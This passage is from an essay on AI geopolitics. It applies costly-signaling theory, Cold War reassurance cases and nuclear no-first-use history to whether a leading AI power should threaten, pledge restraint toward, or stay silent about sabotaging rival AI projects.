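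Her historical example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The Cuban case is less favorable to openness than she suggests. In October 1961 an American official, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly revealed that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba the next year, probably in part to make up for Soviet weakness. Although openness can calm a government that learns it is nearly level with its rival, it may frighten one that learns it is far behind.

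Brundage's chapter argues instead against speed, which he blames for careless development. He also expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer-based task by the end of 2027, while Kreps assumed full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. The ambiguous period may therefore be short whatever governments do, which would make openness the more useful half of Kreps's proposal.

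A preemptive posture also damages openness. If a threat makes followers hurry and hide their progress, the race speeds up and that progress is no easier to see. Kreps acknowledges that openness has its own prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress may lose ground to one that doesn't.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes deliberately giving up the lead. Under its "Plan A", countries would delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies around the world catch up. Each side would also be able to destroy the other's computing power, so the plan still includes a threat, but a mutual one. Of these strategies, it offers the most openness and the most time for safety work, but a government that mainly wants to stay ahead would have to give up that aim.

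### Signals that an aggressor would not send

A promise of restraint proves little if an aggressor would make it too. Kydd (2000) argues that a state can instead reassure others with a costly signal, an action that a peaceful state would risk but an aggressor would not.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains Kydd's model as a game in which two states meet twice. Each is either benign or hostile and doesn't know which the other is. A benign state values mutual cooperation at 2 and exploiting a cooperative partner at 1. A hostile state has the opposite preference. Either kind gets −1 if it cooperates and the other doesn't, and 0 if neither cooperates. The first meeting has different stakes from the second.

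Suppose each state sees a 20% chance that the other is benign. The table shows the expected payoff for each kind of state over both meetings, if cooperating in the first would convince the other side that it was benign.

| Stakes of first meeting (second = 1) | Benign state: cooperate / refuse | Hostile state: cooperate / refuse | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 / 0.04 | 0.28 / 0.08 | Both kinds want to cooperate, so it proves nothing |
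| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only a benign state cooperates |
| 1.0 | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 | Neither cooperates |

Two benign states can recognize each other through cooperation only when the stakes are intermediate. If the stakes are low, a hostile state will also cooperate once to cheat later, and if they are high, even a benign state will be too afraid of being cheated to cooperate.

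Kydd showed that some suitable first step exists however little the states trust each other, but it can be hard to find. When *t*, the chance that the other state is benign, is below one half, these payoffs require the stakes to lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). At 20% trust, the range is 0.4 to 0.67. At 10%, it shrinks to 0.2 to 0.25, and a government that misjudged the stakes or its rival's suspicions could easily miss it.

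Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, who played for money. Benign players cooperated with each other most often at moderate stakes, as Kydd predicted. They sent less than 60% of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so a cooperative signal was better evidence that the sender was benign when the stakes were higher. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs still failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even at moderate stakes. The experimenters had chosen conditions that favored cooperation. Students in a short game can't talk to each other as governments can, but they also had much less to lose.

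The Soviet Union tried both reassurances that required little sacrifice and reassurances that required a lot. In 1982 Leonid Brezhnev pledged never to use nuclear weapons first. *It's Time for a U.S. No First Use Nuclear Policy* recounts that NATO leaders doubted the pledge had any substance, and Gural writes in *Declaratory Policy and Nuclear Competition* that Soviet commanders secretly kept their earlier doctrine.

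In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was much better evidence, because a Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks in place. Kydd uses Gorbachev's policies to illustrate the theory, and Forsberg's *Power, interests and trust* (1999) argues that the end of the Cold War can be told as a story of developing trust.

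The case is a poor test of military signals because Gorbachev was also allowing more political freedom at home, which may have persuaded American leaders at least as much as the withdrawals. Cutting the army also saved money when the Soviet economy was in trouble. Reassurance did not preserve Soviet power either, since the Soviet Union lost its allies in 1989 and broke up in 1991. Other causes mattered more in that collapse, but the example is still discouraging for a leader hoping to protect its position.

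A leader in AI would also have trouble finding an equivalent of the tanks, whose departure satellites could confirm. If the leader removed its secret access to a rival's networks, the rival could not be sure that all of it was gone. Kreps suggests tracking computing power and energy use, which would reveal something about what the leader was building but little about its readiness for sabotage.

### The weaknesses of a pledge

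Nuclear history suggests that a pledge not to sabotage rival AI would do little by itself. *When Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Talmadge, Michelini and Narang, 2024) found that adversaries believed no-first-use pledges by the Soviet Union, China and India only if relations were already fairly good or the pledging country's military was incapable of striking first. The United States clearly fails the second condition, because it would still have missiles and hackers after signing a pledge. The first is doubtful despite the recent friendly summits. Mazarr accepts that trust is too low for promises to solve the problem, but sees them as a base for further measures.

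Governments can also drop a pledge when it no longer suits them. The Belfer Center explains that Moscow repudiated the Soviet pledge after the Cold War, when its conventional forces had become much weaker than NATO's. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Declaratory Policy and Negative Security Assurances* dates the change to 1993. A leading AI project would face a similar temptation. It gives up little by promising not to attack while it is comfortably ahead, but it gives up much more by keeping that promise when a follower is about to overtake it, which is also when the follower most needs to rely on the promise.

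Costly signals can show that today's leader is benign, but they don't solve the commitment problem, because they can't bind its successors.

A hostile follower could also exploit restraint by accepting the leader's promise, using the calm to catch up, and then attacking or dominating the leader. Even a friendly follower might be about to release a system that its own developers could not control, and the leader could not interfere without breaking an unconditional pledge. The intelligence gathering and continued investment that Mazarr proposes reduce the danger from a hostile follower but don't remove the danger from an uncontrollable system.

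The leader could instead promise not to sabotage any project that stayed below an agreed limit and admitted inspectors. This follows Mueller's advice that rewards should depend on continued good behavior, and it would reassure a compliant follower in a way that a one-sided threat does not. However, the promise would also imply a threat against projects that crossed the limit, so it would need the reliable measurement that MAIM's critics consider impossible.

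### Keeping the capability and saying nothing

A leader might instead make no promises or threats but keep the means to suppress a rival. If the rival can already see those means, a declaration might seem to change little. Talmadge, describing research on nuclear pledges, argues that fear of a first strike depends on political and military conditions, whether or not a formal pledge exists. Narang and Panda (2021), in *Sole Purpose Is Not No First Use*, similarly observe that adversaries care more about what American nuclear weapons can do than about what the US government says.

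But these findings concern promises, and a threat can be more informative. Peaceful and aggressive leaders both have reason to promise restraint, but a peaceful leader has much less reason to announce that it is ready to attack. In an example with invented numbers, a follower initially sees a 50% chance that the leader would sabotage its project, and expects the two kinds of leader to behave as follows.

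| Leader's statement | Leaders that would attack | Leaders that would not | Follower's new estimate of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Says nothing | 35% | 40% | 47% |
| Promises restraint | 35% | 50% | 41% |

On these numbers, a threat raises the follower's fear by 25 points compared with silence, while a promise lowers it by only nine. The gap would be smaller if the follower were already nearly certain that the leader would attack, as it might be after finding the leader's hackers in its power grid.

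Allies give the leader another reason to stay silent about preemption. Narang and Panda note that allies care a great deal about what the United States declares, because their survival may depend on it. American AI companies rely on factories and equipment in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A declared readiness to attack Chinese data centers would worry governments that China could retaliate against, and they might distance themselves from American policy.

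If the leader stays silent, a follower doesn't know which actions would provoke a response and has no assurance that holding back would keep it safe. Silence also adds to the ambiguity that Kreps considers the main danger. In its work on nuclear threats, the Carnegie Endowment warns against both exaggerating a rival's ambiguous gestures and dismissing them as bluff. A follower that knows only what the leader can do could make either mistake. Hidden cyber capabilities were especially destabilizing in Intelligence Rising.

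Washington would also find it hard to stay silent, because plans leak, as Kennedy's thinking about China's bomb did in 1963. A leaked plan to sabotage Chinese AI could alarm Beijing more than an open threat, much as the news of Moscow's private inquiries did in 1969, because it would look like a real intention rather than a message meant for China.
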